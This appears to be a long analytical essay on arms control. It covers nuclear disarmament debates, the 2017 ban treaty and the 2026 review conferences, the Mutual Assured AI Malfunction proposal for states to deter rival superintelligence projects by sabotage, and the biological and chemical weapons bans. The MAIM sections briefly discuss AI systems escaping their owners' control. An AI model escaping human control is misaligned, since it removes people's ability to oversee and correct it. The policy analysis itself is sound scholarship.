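Egeland focuses more on the people who work on reducing nuclear dangers. He borrows the term "nonproliferation complex" from Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka, who use it for the think tanks, university programs and expert groups in this field. According to Craig and Ruzicka, these organizations called for eventual disarmament in 1995 while lobbying hard for an indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that did little to strengthen its disarmament provisions. In 2009 a new German coalition promised to work for the removal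 of American nuclear weapons from Germany. Several prominent experts, some of them former officials, objected that this would damage NATO. The government backed down and the weapons stayed.

Egeland also counted 728 *New York Times* articles from 2017 to 2019 that mentioned nuclear weapons. Just over two-thirds were about Iran, which had none, or North Korea, which had the smallest arsenal. Only 30 discussed modernization or arms racing by the United States and the other established powers. These counts don't establish that experts directed attention this way. The German case is also ambiguous, because nervous allies gave the government other reasons to retreat. The 1995 lobbying is better evidence, because the experts pressed for a particular outcome and got it.

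The last proposed way that negotiations helped make nuclear weapons permanent is by quieting the public. Protest against fallout in the 1950s and early 1960s helped produce the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. With the fallout mostly gone, the protests faded. The treaty dealt with the visible part of the problem but let weapons development continue, and the United States went on to explode far more devices underground than it had in the atmosphere.

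Schell explained the period after 1989 somewhat differently. He called the Cold War an instrument of education as well as a source of danger, and thought the education ended with it. On that account, people lost interest because the enemy had disappeared, and the start of talks had little to do with it. The 1963 example has the same difficulty, since relations between the superpowers also improved after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

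### The case for arms control

The Arms Control Association's *The Folly of Disparaging Arms Control* (2000) answered Schell within weeks. It credited START with cutting deployed long-range warheads by almost half from Cold War levels, and expected the next treaty to bring the reduction to about 80 percent. It also noted that the five nuclear powers had promised "unequivocally" at that year's NPT conference to eliminate their arsenals. It argued that each successful step would show governments that they could live safely with fewer weapons, until abolition became attainable. A president who instead announced a timetable for abolition, it argued, would have little public support and would be trying to bind successors who might not agree.

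The argument has proved a poor forecast. The next treaty, START III, never came about, and the five powers have not kept their promise. The association could fairly reply that the process broke off before anyone could see where it led. But the method depended on decades of steady cooperation, so its failure to survive changes of government and bad relations counts against it.

A stronger defense is that arms control did not displace disarmament, because no government with a large arsenal was ever ready to give it up. Even the officials who issued the sweeping 1961 principles gave them little support. The most serious exception came at Reykjavik in 1986. UNIDIR's *International Order, Arms Control and Disarmament* describes how Reagan and Gorbachev tried there to get rid of all nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's missile defense program to the laboratory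 for ten years, and Reagan refused. The ABM Treaty, an existing arms control agreement, did play a part, since the two leaders were arguing partly about what it allowed. But neither turned down abolition because a smaller agreement was available. The smaller agreement, on intermediate-range missiles, came a year later and grew out of the failed attempt.

Defenders also argue that abolition could be dangerous if political relations stayed as they are. Suppose a government secretly kept, say, ten warheads. They would make almost no difference against a rival with 1,500, but would be a monopoly if every other country had disarmed. Each government would know this and have a reason to prepare to rearm, so a crisis could turn into a race to rebuild. A group of Harvard scholars made this case in 1983, adding that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make a bomb. Nikki Haley, then the US ambassador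 to the United Nations, made a simpler version of the argument in 2017 when she rejected a ban that would disarm the United States while "bad actors" kept their weapons.

Schell replied that countries which had given up their own arsenals would have the will and the conventional strength to stop any country that cheated. He also distinguished between destroying the last warhead, which might take a very long time, and committing to do so, which could begin to change behavior at once. Egeland questions how useful a small nuclear monopoly would be. American nuclear weapons did not make the governments of Afghanistan, Serbia or Iraq give in, and those of Britain and Israel did not prevent the Falklands and Yom Kippur wars. These examples suggest that nuclear blackmail does not work when the stakes are limited, but they are less reassuring about a state that faced defeat and had the world's only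 bombs.

The closer arsenals get to zero, the more a few hidden warheads matter, so a government that judges every cut by its effect on first-strike stability will find a reason to stop before reaching zero. Arms control can therefore reduce arsenals for decades without eliminating them.

### What would settle the question

If arms control prevented disarmament, the archives should contain at least one case in which leaders who could have achieved abolition gave it up because a treaty on limits was easier. Reykjavik is the nearest candidate, and it does not fit. Arsenals not limited by any treaty should also have been easier to abolish. No treaty limits the size of the Israeli, Indian, Pakistani or North Korean arsenals, and the NPT does not recognize these countries as nuclear-weapon states, yet all four have kept their weapons. South Africa, the only country to build an arsenal and then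 destroy it, did so while its whole political system was changing. This comparison favors the view that disarmament depends on politics, but it is not decisive, because the four may have copied the recognized powers, as Schell believed India had.

The years after 1991 are harder for defenders of arms control to explain. American officials had long said that Soviet hostility and secrecy made disarmament impossible. If politics had been the only obstacle, the collapse of the Soviet Union should have led to at least a serious attempt at abolition. *U.S. Arms Control Policy in a Time Warp* (2001), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, found that American thinking had not changed to match the new situation. In January 2000, Russian negotiators proposed a ceiling of 1,500 long-range warheads for each side. American officials would not go below a range of 2,000 to 2,500, which they said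 deterrence required. Ten years later, in New START, they accepted a limit close to the Russian proposal. Although Russia had not proposed abolition, its offer shows that for a time the standard of stability kept numbers higher than Russia required.

The evidence supports a limited version of the critics' case. Arms control helped preserve a way of thinking that made thousands of warheads seem prudent even after the Cold War ended. The doctrine of deterrence is also partly to blame, and it would have existed without any treaties. Arms control did not prevent abolition, because governments were not prepared to accept abolition anyway.

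The end of New START provides a further test. If treaties were reducing pressure on governments to disarm, that pressure should now grow, and if they were limiting arsenals, the number of weapons should rise. Ten months is too short to judge, although United Nations officials already expect the global stockpile to grow.

### The 2017 ban

Non-nuclear states and campaigners, led by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), pursued the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to ban the weapons without waiting for the nuclear powers, which could join later. Diplomats adopted the text on July 7, 2017, and the treaty entered into force on January 22, 2021.

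Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, according to the text in the *NPT Briefing Book* (2026). They also may not transfer, receive, use or threaten to use them, or host another country's. Unlike the NPT, the treaty applies the same rules to every member. A nuclear-armed state could join after disarming, or join first and then destroy its weapons on an agreed timetable.

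More than half of the world's countries had signed or joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) by September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026) reported 75 full members and another 26 signatories by late November 2026. Support is broad even in Asia, where the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* counts 33 of 45 states as members, signatories or other supporters. The opponents there are the region's five nuclear-armed states, plus Japan and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear protection.

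No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban. The most obvious reason is that joining would require a government to give up its weapons while its rivals kept theirs. In public, officials usually defend a gradual approach. In 2015, when the ban was still a proposal, the French delegation at the United Nations called step-by-step disarmament "the only realistic approach", and the Russian delegation suggested that supporters of a ban were under a dangerous illusion. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* also records the view that the ban divides countries and could undermine the older NPT. Japan rejected the ban in 2017, saying it differed from Japan's own approach to a world free of nuclear weapons.

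Supporters of the ban treaty did not expect the nuclear powers to sign soon. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes the aim as a "crisis of legitimacy" around possessing nuclear weapons. It compares the ban with the campaigns that ended the slave trade and colonialism, in which states that had resisted a new standard eventually accepted it. This strategy targets the first route to entrenchment, since it would withdraw the acceptance that the NPT's categories had given the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. At the ban treaty's first review conference, in 2026, ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, objected to stability management, saying, "There is no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability."

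### Both treaties in 2026

The members of the NPT met in New York from late April to May 22, 2026, and failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the breakdown largely to one line in an eight-page draft, barring Iran from ever seeking, developing or acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the line. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites under international inspection. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat in charge, never put the text to a decision because he could see there was no consensus, and he called the result "disastrous for this regime".

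The earlier failures had similar causes. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement because of a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to wording about the Ukrainian nuclear plant that its forces had occupied. Each time, a regional dispute stopped the members from agreeing on anything, including Article VI. The treaty remains in force, and delegates in 2026 still expressed general support for it.

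Delegates to the ban treaty's conference, held from November 30 to December 4, adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The declaration condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other states to join the treaty, according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Consensus was easier to reach because the governments that would have to disarm had not joined the treaty.

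The Arms Control Association's statement to that conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), credited the ban with strengthening the norms against nuclear threats and testing. But it said the ban had not put enough pressure on the nuclear powers and was not an adequate response by itself. The association asked the members, who support abolition, to help bring back traditional arms control by pressing the United States, Russia and China to freeze their forces, add no warheads to existing missiles, and return to negotiations.

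## Deterrence by sabotage: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. Each major power would be ready to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and would not attempt its own because rivals could sabotage it too. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War standoff between two secure nuclear forces.

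Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will threaten each other's most dangerous AI projects whether or not anyone plans it, and they think this has already begun. They also recommend that governments turn these threats into an orderly standoff. A critic who shows that the standoff is unlikely has answered only the prediction, because the standoff might still be worth trying to bring about.

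### Why a state would attack a rival's project

A state that sees a rival close to superintelligence has a reason to intervene whether or not the rival would keep control of the system. With control, the rival might be able to dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, the system would endanger every country. The state therefore does not need to know which outcome is more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect a decisive lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own. A lead of a few months may matter little while humans do much of the research, but during a recursion the leader might make years of progress in those months and use it to build missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons that no one else could match. They argue that reassurance would not help much, since Russia,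 for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

States also have the means to interfere. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. In 2025 security at most AI companies was weak enough for a capable government to get in, and the best chips came through a fragile supply chain. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that companies would rather spend on the race.

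Some critics doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance at all. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that China stayed about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025, that it could probably steal American models, and that well-protected nuclear forces might survive anything a superintelligence could devise. If the gap stays small, nobody has much reason to attack. A defender of MAIM who commented on their essay agreed that the gap is what matters, and added that stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. The disagreement is therefore about whether a recursion would turn a lead of months into a much larger one, and no one has yet seen a full recursion.

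### From espionage to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the responses as an escalation ladder, from mild and secret to severe and open. The first step is espionage, which a state uses to learn how close its rivals are. The second is covert sabotage that degrades a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Open cyberattacks come next, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A rival that ignores one step can still back down before the next.

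Several measures are meant to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell each other which kinds of project they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. They would also agree to inspections, which could help a worried government tell whether a data center was being used to pursue superintelligence or to run consumer chatbots.

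The oddest measure is to limit how well AI projects are protected. Governments would deliberately leave data centers vulnerable to sabotage, much as the ABM Treaty left cities vulnerable to nuclear missiles.

MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. The second is nonproliferation, the set of restrictions aimed at terrorists. The third is competitiveness, which includes using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. It also includes making AI chips in the United States, because the country depends heavily on Taiwan for them.

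Nonproliferation and competitiveness are both hard to combine with MAIM. Nonproliferation requires strong security around AI models, but MAIM works only if a superpower can still get through that security. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* states that a government that wants MAIM to work should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, which is meant to keep out even the most capable states. A company could in principle stop criminals without stopping Chinese or American intelligence, but only within a rather narrow range of security levels. Competitiveness creates a similar difficulty, because general improvements in AI programming also bring automated AI research closer.

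The standoff is supposed to last only some years. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to start with each country's own spies and hackers and gradually give way to verified, enforceable agreements. As Delaney reads the longer-term plan, the United States and China would increase their AI capabilities slowly and together, and either could still be sabotaged if it tried to break away.

### A decision model with invented numbers

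By MAIM's logic, a state sabotages a rival's project when it expects to lose more from the rival's success than from sabotage and retaliation. Let *p* be the state's estimate of the chance that the project will bring the rival dominance, *L* the loss it would then suffer, and *C* the loss it expects from attacking. If sabotage always works, the state attacks when *pL* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*.

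Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a state would lose 100 points if its rival became dominant and 2 points by carrying out sabotage. Sabotage also has a one-in-five chance of provoking retaliation, in which case the state would lose another 90. The expected loss from attacking is therefore 2 + 0.2 × 90 = 20 points, so the state attacks whenever it thinks the chance of rival dominance is above 20 percent.

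A state considering sabotage has to estimate, from incomplete evidence, the chance that a rival's AI project is a real bid for dominance. Suppose it faces 100 large AI projects. Ten are real bids that will succeed if left alone, and 90 are ordinary commercial projects. Its intelligence services flag eight of the ten real bids, but also 18 of the 90 harmless projects.

That makes 26 alarms, of which eight are correct. The chance that any one alarm is correct is therefore 8/26, or about 31 percent. This is above the threshold, so the state attacks all 26 projects. Of the 74 projects that raised no alarm, only two (about 3 percent) are real bids, so the state leaves all 74 alone. It has followed its rule every time, but 18 of its 26 attacks were needless and it missed two real bids.

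| Policy (invented numbers) | Attacks | Needless attacks | Real bids missed | Total cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never attack | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Attack after every alarm | 26 | 18 | 2 | 720 |
| The same, with inspections that cut false alarms to 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 400 |
| Perfect knowledge | 10 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

A government can know that most of its attacks will be mistakes and still prefer attacking to waiting, because it loses 720 by attacking and 1,000 by waiting. Inspections would nearly halve the attacker's losses. They would also spare the owners of 16 harmless projects, whose losses the table leaves out, so both the attacker and the owners have a reason to want inspections.

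The result depends heavily on how much the state thinks it would lose if a rival succeeded. If it puts that loss at 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 2 percent. Even projects that have raised no alarm exceed that threshold, so the state attacks all 100. If the loss stays at 100 but sabotage has only a 50 percent chance of stopping a project, an attack prevents half as much expected loss. The threshold then doubles from 20 to 40 percent, so the state attacks nothing and all ten bids succeed.

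### Observing a rival's progress

How many mistakes a real government would make depends on how well it can follow a rival's research. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, is pessimistic. His paper *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains that spies and satellites can track chips, data centers and total computing power, but progress may come instead from better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that cost much less to develop than American frontier models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

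Arnold also worries that a breakthrough might happen before anyone outside could understand it. Scale is another concern, because at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models, some of them across several sites. A government with a secret project would have good reason to spread false information that made it look further behind. And spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its methods to get ahead, so the monitoring that MAIM needs could make the rivalry worse.

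Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments would spy on and fear one another's projects even without a doctrine of sabotage, and that MAIM at least gives governments reasons to accept inspections and chips whose location can be verified.

This is a good answer as long as the doctrine does not change how often governments attack, but it probably would. Hendrycks and Khoja expect sabotage of a superintelligence project to become more acceptable as officials understand the danger. If the rival also comes to accept it, retaliation becomes less likely and attacking becomes less risky. In the example, removing the risk of retaliation cuts the attacker's loss from 20 to 2 and the threshold for attacking from 20 percent to 2 percent, so the state again attacks everything. Each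 attack does less harm, but far more of them are needless. Making sabotage safer may therefore not make the standoff more stable unless inspections also improve.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who also worked on the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, raises another problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025), where he writes for himself and not for the institute. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs some way of observing its rivals before it can make a precise threat. Abecassis thinks the state might have to threaten other targets first, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, and that other governments would have good reason to treat this as blackmail.

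### Where to draw the line

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three of them concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, others must be able to see it cross, and everyone must understand where the line is. The other four are that the threatening state has the means to act, that it has the will, that the threatened harm outweighs the expected gain, and that the other government responds to harms and benefits.

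Hendrycks has suggested drawing a fairly concrete line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis thinks this is dangerously late. Some people expect a recursion to take days or weeks, which would leave little time to detect it and agree on a response. A government could also approach the line gradually, automating a little more research each month so that no single step seemed worth a war, a tactic diplomats call salami slicing. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make automation possible, would not solve the problem, because developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities and often improve them considerably after its main training.

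In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. If talks fail to establish a line, Hendrycks and Khoja say, mild sabotage can show that a project has gone too far. They concede that a threat tied to a term as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be useless.

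The power grid is a weaker example than they suggest. The limit is vague in both cases, but everybody would notice if the grid went down, whereas a recursion would take place inside a data center. An ambiguous threat may still persuade a cautious government to stay well away from the limit, but it is less likely to work on one that believes it can approach the limit unnoticed.

### When sabotage only causes delay

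Deterrence can work by denial, which convinces a rival that its plan will fail, or by punishment, which convinces it that even success would not be worth the consequences. MAIM relies mainly on denial, and Abecassis doubts that sabotage can deliver it. Developers monitor training closely and can restore a saved copy if someone tampers with a model. Attacks on hardware rarely reach all of it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, which he acknowledges are a small sample, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and this slowed both projects without stopping them.

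Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND found a related weakness in their commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage. It therefore has little more to lose by defying the threat, and the program might survive.

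Using the same invented numbers, suppose the project costs 10, success is worth 100 to its owner, and sabotage ends any project that an outsider detects. Two real bids in ten escape detection, so the average return on going ahead is 0.2 × 100 − 10, or 10. Stopping returns nothing, so the government goes ahead. To deter it, rivals would have to impose a further penalty of more than 12.5 on each project they detected, since 0.8 × 12.5 = 10. That penalty would be punishment, which Abecassis considers much more likely to escalate than denial.

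Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A government that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Threats aimed specifically at a recursion might push it toward safer methods. If it still built a fortified data center and refused to negotiate, others would at least know what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any government facing such a response would continue no matter the consequences.

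Extra costs do help, since a project in the example that costs more than 20 is no longer worthwhile at the same odds. But a government pays for protection to improve those odds. If protection raised the chance of success from 20 to 50 percent, a project costing 30 would still gain 20 on average after costs. The stronger part of the reply is that delay has value in itself. Six months may be enough to complete a safety test or reach an agreement, if governments use the time for that.

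### The risk of escalation

A government that attacks an American or Chinese data center also has to consider how that country will respond. In 2018 the first Trump administration said in its review of nuclear policy that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, which would make their threat of sabotage not credible. Rehman and colleagues worry more about a premature attack based on poor intelligence, and describe the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive".

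Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attempting to gain total dominance is unilateral and coercive, while threatening to stop that attempt is self-defense. They also think the risk of war exists with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it had no hope of stealing or disrupting a rival's work. An agreed escalation ladder gives governments other steps to try before war.

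Their argument is persuasive if the only alternative is a race without rules. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence and cooperation over a race, points out that mutual deterrence would slow both sides instead of speeding them up, as racing does. But it also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. So MAIM depends on governments continuing to leave their most valuable technology open to attack.

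### Whether the standoff would settle

A standoff is an equilibrium if no government can do better by changing its own policy alone. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States might be tempted to abandon MAIM and instead promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortify its data centers, and hide how far its research has progressed. They call this policy risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without clear red lines, and it leaves the United States a chance of winning. Abecassis likewise doubts that either power is satisfied enough with its present position to accept a balance.

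Fear of attack creates another incentive to break away. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. In the nuclear case, forces that could survive a first strike eased the same problem. MAIM has no direct equivalent, because it requires both sides' AI projects to remain vulnerable. The danger is smaller if a country whose data centers have been destroyed can still destroy its rival's, since an attacker then gains less by striking first.

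Hendrycks and Khoja consider it unhelpful to judge MAIM by the textbook conditions for nuclear deterrence, which have also been strained in practice at times. In their view, MAIM only has to last until verification is ready. A temporary standoff can work without being a true equilibrium if breaking it takes long enough. For MAIM, fortifying data centers must take longer than building an inspection system, since both projects would probably start at about the same time.

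Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He gives a 60 percent chance that China, if it expected this, would carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The figures are personal judgments, and he notes that the steps influence one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight. He considers the strategic reasoning for sabotage strong, but thinks governments may find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to attack something they have always treated as ordinary business.

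### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Hendrycks and colleagues use MAD partly to explain MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say the case for MAIM rests on the features of AI itself. The two kinds of deterrence differ in ways that affect how governments would behave in a crisis.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat is meant to prevent | The use of weapons a rival already has | The development of a new capability |
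| When the threatening state acts | After an attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What triggers the response | A launch that sensors can detect | A judgment about research progress |
| Effect of carrying out the threat | Near-certain devastation | Delay or loss of a project, with uncertain success |
| Effect of waiting | Little loss, if the retaliatory force can survive | Possible loss of the only chance to act |
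| Danger to the owner | Weapons stay inert until someone launches them | The system may escape its owner's control |

Timing is probably the most important difference. A president with submarines at sea can wait for better information because retaliation will still be possible later. Under MAIM, sabotage may no longer be possible once a rival has succeeded, so a worried government faces pressure to act while the evidence is still poor. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM does not, because a project owner may hold back for fear of sabotage by anyone.

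They suggest that American action against Iran's nuclear program is a closer parallel than MAD. There too, a stronger power uses force to stop a rival from acquiring a capability. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States, China and Russia all have them. Force also has not settled the Iranian question, which still divided the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2026.

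The danger that an AI project poses to its owner encourages restraint if the owner believes in it. Suppose the government that expected to gain 10 from going ahead now thinks that a successful project has a 30 percent chance of escaping control, which would mean a loss of 100 for that government. The value of success falls from 100 to 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100, or 40. With a one-in-five chance of avoiding sabotage, the average return becomes 0.2 × 40 − 10, or −2, and the project is no longer worthwhile. Convincing officials that they could lose control might therefore deter them more effectively than a further threat of attack. Fear of a rival has the opposite effect because it makes not succeeding look worse.

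### Formal models

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the decision to strike first in a nuclear standoff with the decision to deploy a powerful AI system first. In the nuclear case, let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* the cost of acting. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

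*V\** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

With invented values of 10 for *I*, 1,000 for *D* and one half for π, the prize must be worth 1,020. If the damage doubles to 2,000, the prize must be worth 2,020, so a government must stand to gain more before it attacks when the war would be more destructive.

In the AI race, *D* drops out of the equation. Waiting does not make a global disaster any less likely, so the size of the disaster gives a government no additional reason to wait. In the model, the crucial difference from the nuclear standoff is that there is no second-strike threat. Effective sabotage would partly replace that threat, because a government that waited could also stop its rival from going ahead. This helps explain MAIM's appeal and why so much depends on whether sabotage works.

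*Are We Doomed to an AI Race?* presents a more hopeful view of self-interest. The 2026 paper models two states that each choose to race or pause, and calculates how great the downsides of racing must be before pausing is in their interest. The size of the gap between them matters because the leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. The paper builds on earlier work that describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Threats of sabotage can help by adding to the downsides of racing, and inspections by giving each side that confidence.

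Most of the debate assumes only two powers. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage because it has less chance of competing. In the invented example, one state wrongly raises the alarm about 20 percent of harmless projects and misses 20 percent of real bids. If three such states watch independently and any of them will attack after an alarm, a real bid escapes all three less than 1 percent of the time, and racing is no longer worthwhile. But a harmless project then has a 49 percent chance of being attacked at least once, rising to 67 percent with five states. In reality the states would often see the same misleading evidence, so their errors would overlap and both effects would be smaller. Some might also leave the attack to others to avoid retaliation.

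### Proposals to revise or replace MAIM

RAND researchers have since proposed approaches that rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances to the other side, and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) focuses on resilience. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI systems and infrastructure harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter the military capabilities that rivals gain from AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

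Resilience would reduce the value of a lead and therefore the reason to attack. But it conflicts with MAIM if it includes protecting the data centers that MAIM would leave exposed. It also offers little protection against loss of control, because a country that can withstand an AI-equipped enemy may still be unable to control its own system.

Abecassis would keep the threat but apply it much earlier. His red lines would cover manufacturing advanced chips, or concentrating enough computing power in data centers to train frontier models. Outsiders can observe a chip factory or a large data center far more easily than a change in how a laboratory does its research, and they would have years to respond instead of weeks. But states would give up or postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI. MAIM's aim would also change from balancing rival frontier projects to preventing them from starting.

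## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

A treaty is an alternative to sabotage for stopping a rival from building something dangerous. The major powers have twice joined worldwide bans on weapons that some of them already had. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created a permanent inspectorate, which also watched members destroy their stocks. The United States, Russia and China belong to both conventions, though none has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

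### What the conventions prohibit

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but governments could still make and store them. Lamberth and Scharre note that Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the agreement would no longer bind them if any country broke it. In practice, this made the protocol a promise not to use the weapons first.

The later conventions also ban possession. Members of the biological convention undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or keep the weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

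Both conventions define a weapon by its purpose, because they could not simply ban materials that also have peaceful uses. Vaccine makers grow dangerous microbes, water companies use chlorine, and plastics factories use phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War. The biological ban covers any germ or toxin whose kind or amount has "no justification" in medicine, protection or other peaceful work, and the chemical ban applies a similar test to toxic chemicals.

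A purpose test also covers substances that nobody has invented yet. Earlier bans were more specific. Lamberth and Scharre describe how governments before 1914 outlawed poison gas only when projectiles released it, so it was technically legal for the German army to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915.

The Chemical Weapons Convention adds lists of chemicals to the purpose test. A country may hold no more than one metric ton in total of the most dangerous ones, such as sarin and mustard gas, for research, medicine and testing protective equipment. Chemicals with wider industrial uses are legal in larger amounts, but companies must report them and may face inspections. Using chlorine as a weapon violates the convention even though chlorine is not on any list.

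### A ban without inspectors

When Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in the late 1960s, it said that verification was not technically possible. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and because microbes multiply, a government could destroy its whole stock and later regrow it from a vial. Verification mattered less to the Nixon administration, which gave up the American program in 1969 because it considered the weapons militarily useless. Under the resulting treaty, a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

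The Soviet Union joined the ban and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Much of it operated through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility for the outbreak in 1992.

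These revelations led governments to negotiate a verification protocol in the 1990s. Members would have declared their most relevant laboratories, accepted visits to them, and allowed investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating harder. Both arguments have some force. Inspectors could hardly have searched every laboratory, but an enterprise the size of Biopreparat would have been hard to pass off as legitimate.

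Without inspectors, accusations tend to remain unresolved. The US State Department's report on compliance during 2002 and 2003 named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria as possessing or pursuing biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The biological section of the 2025 edition covers only China, North Korea, Iran and Russia (U.S. State Department, 2025). No international inspection established whether Cuba had ever had a program. The 2025 report says that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" program, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). That may well be true, but American intelligence was also confident in 2003 that Iraq had biological weapons, and searchers found none.

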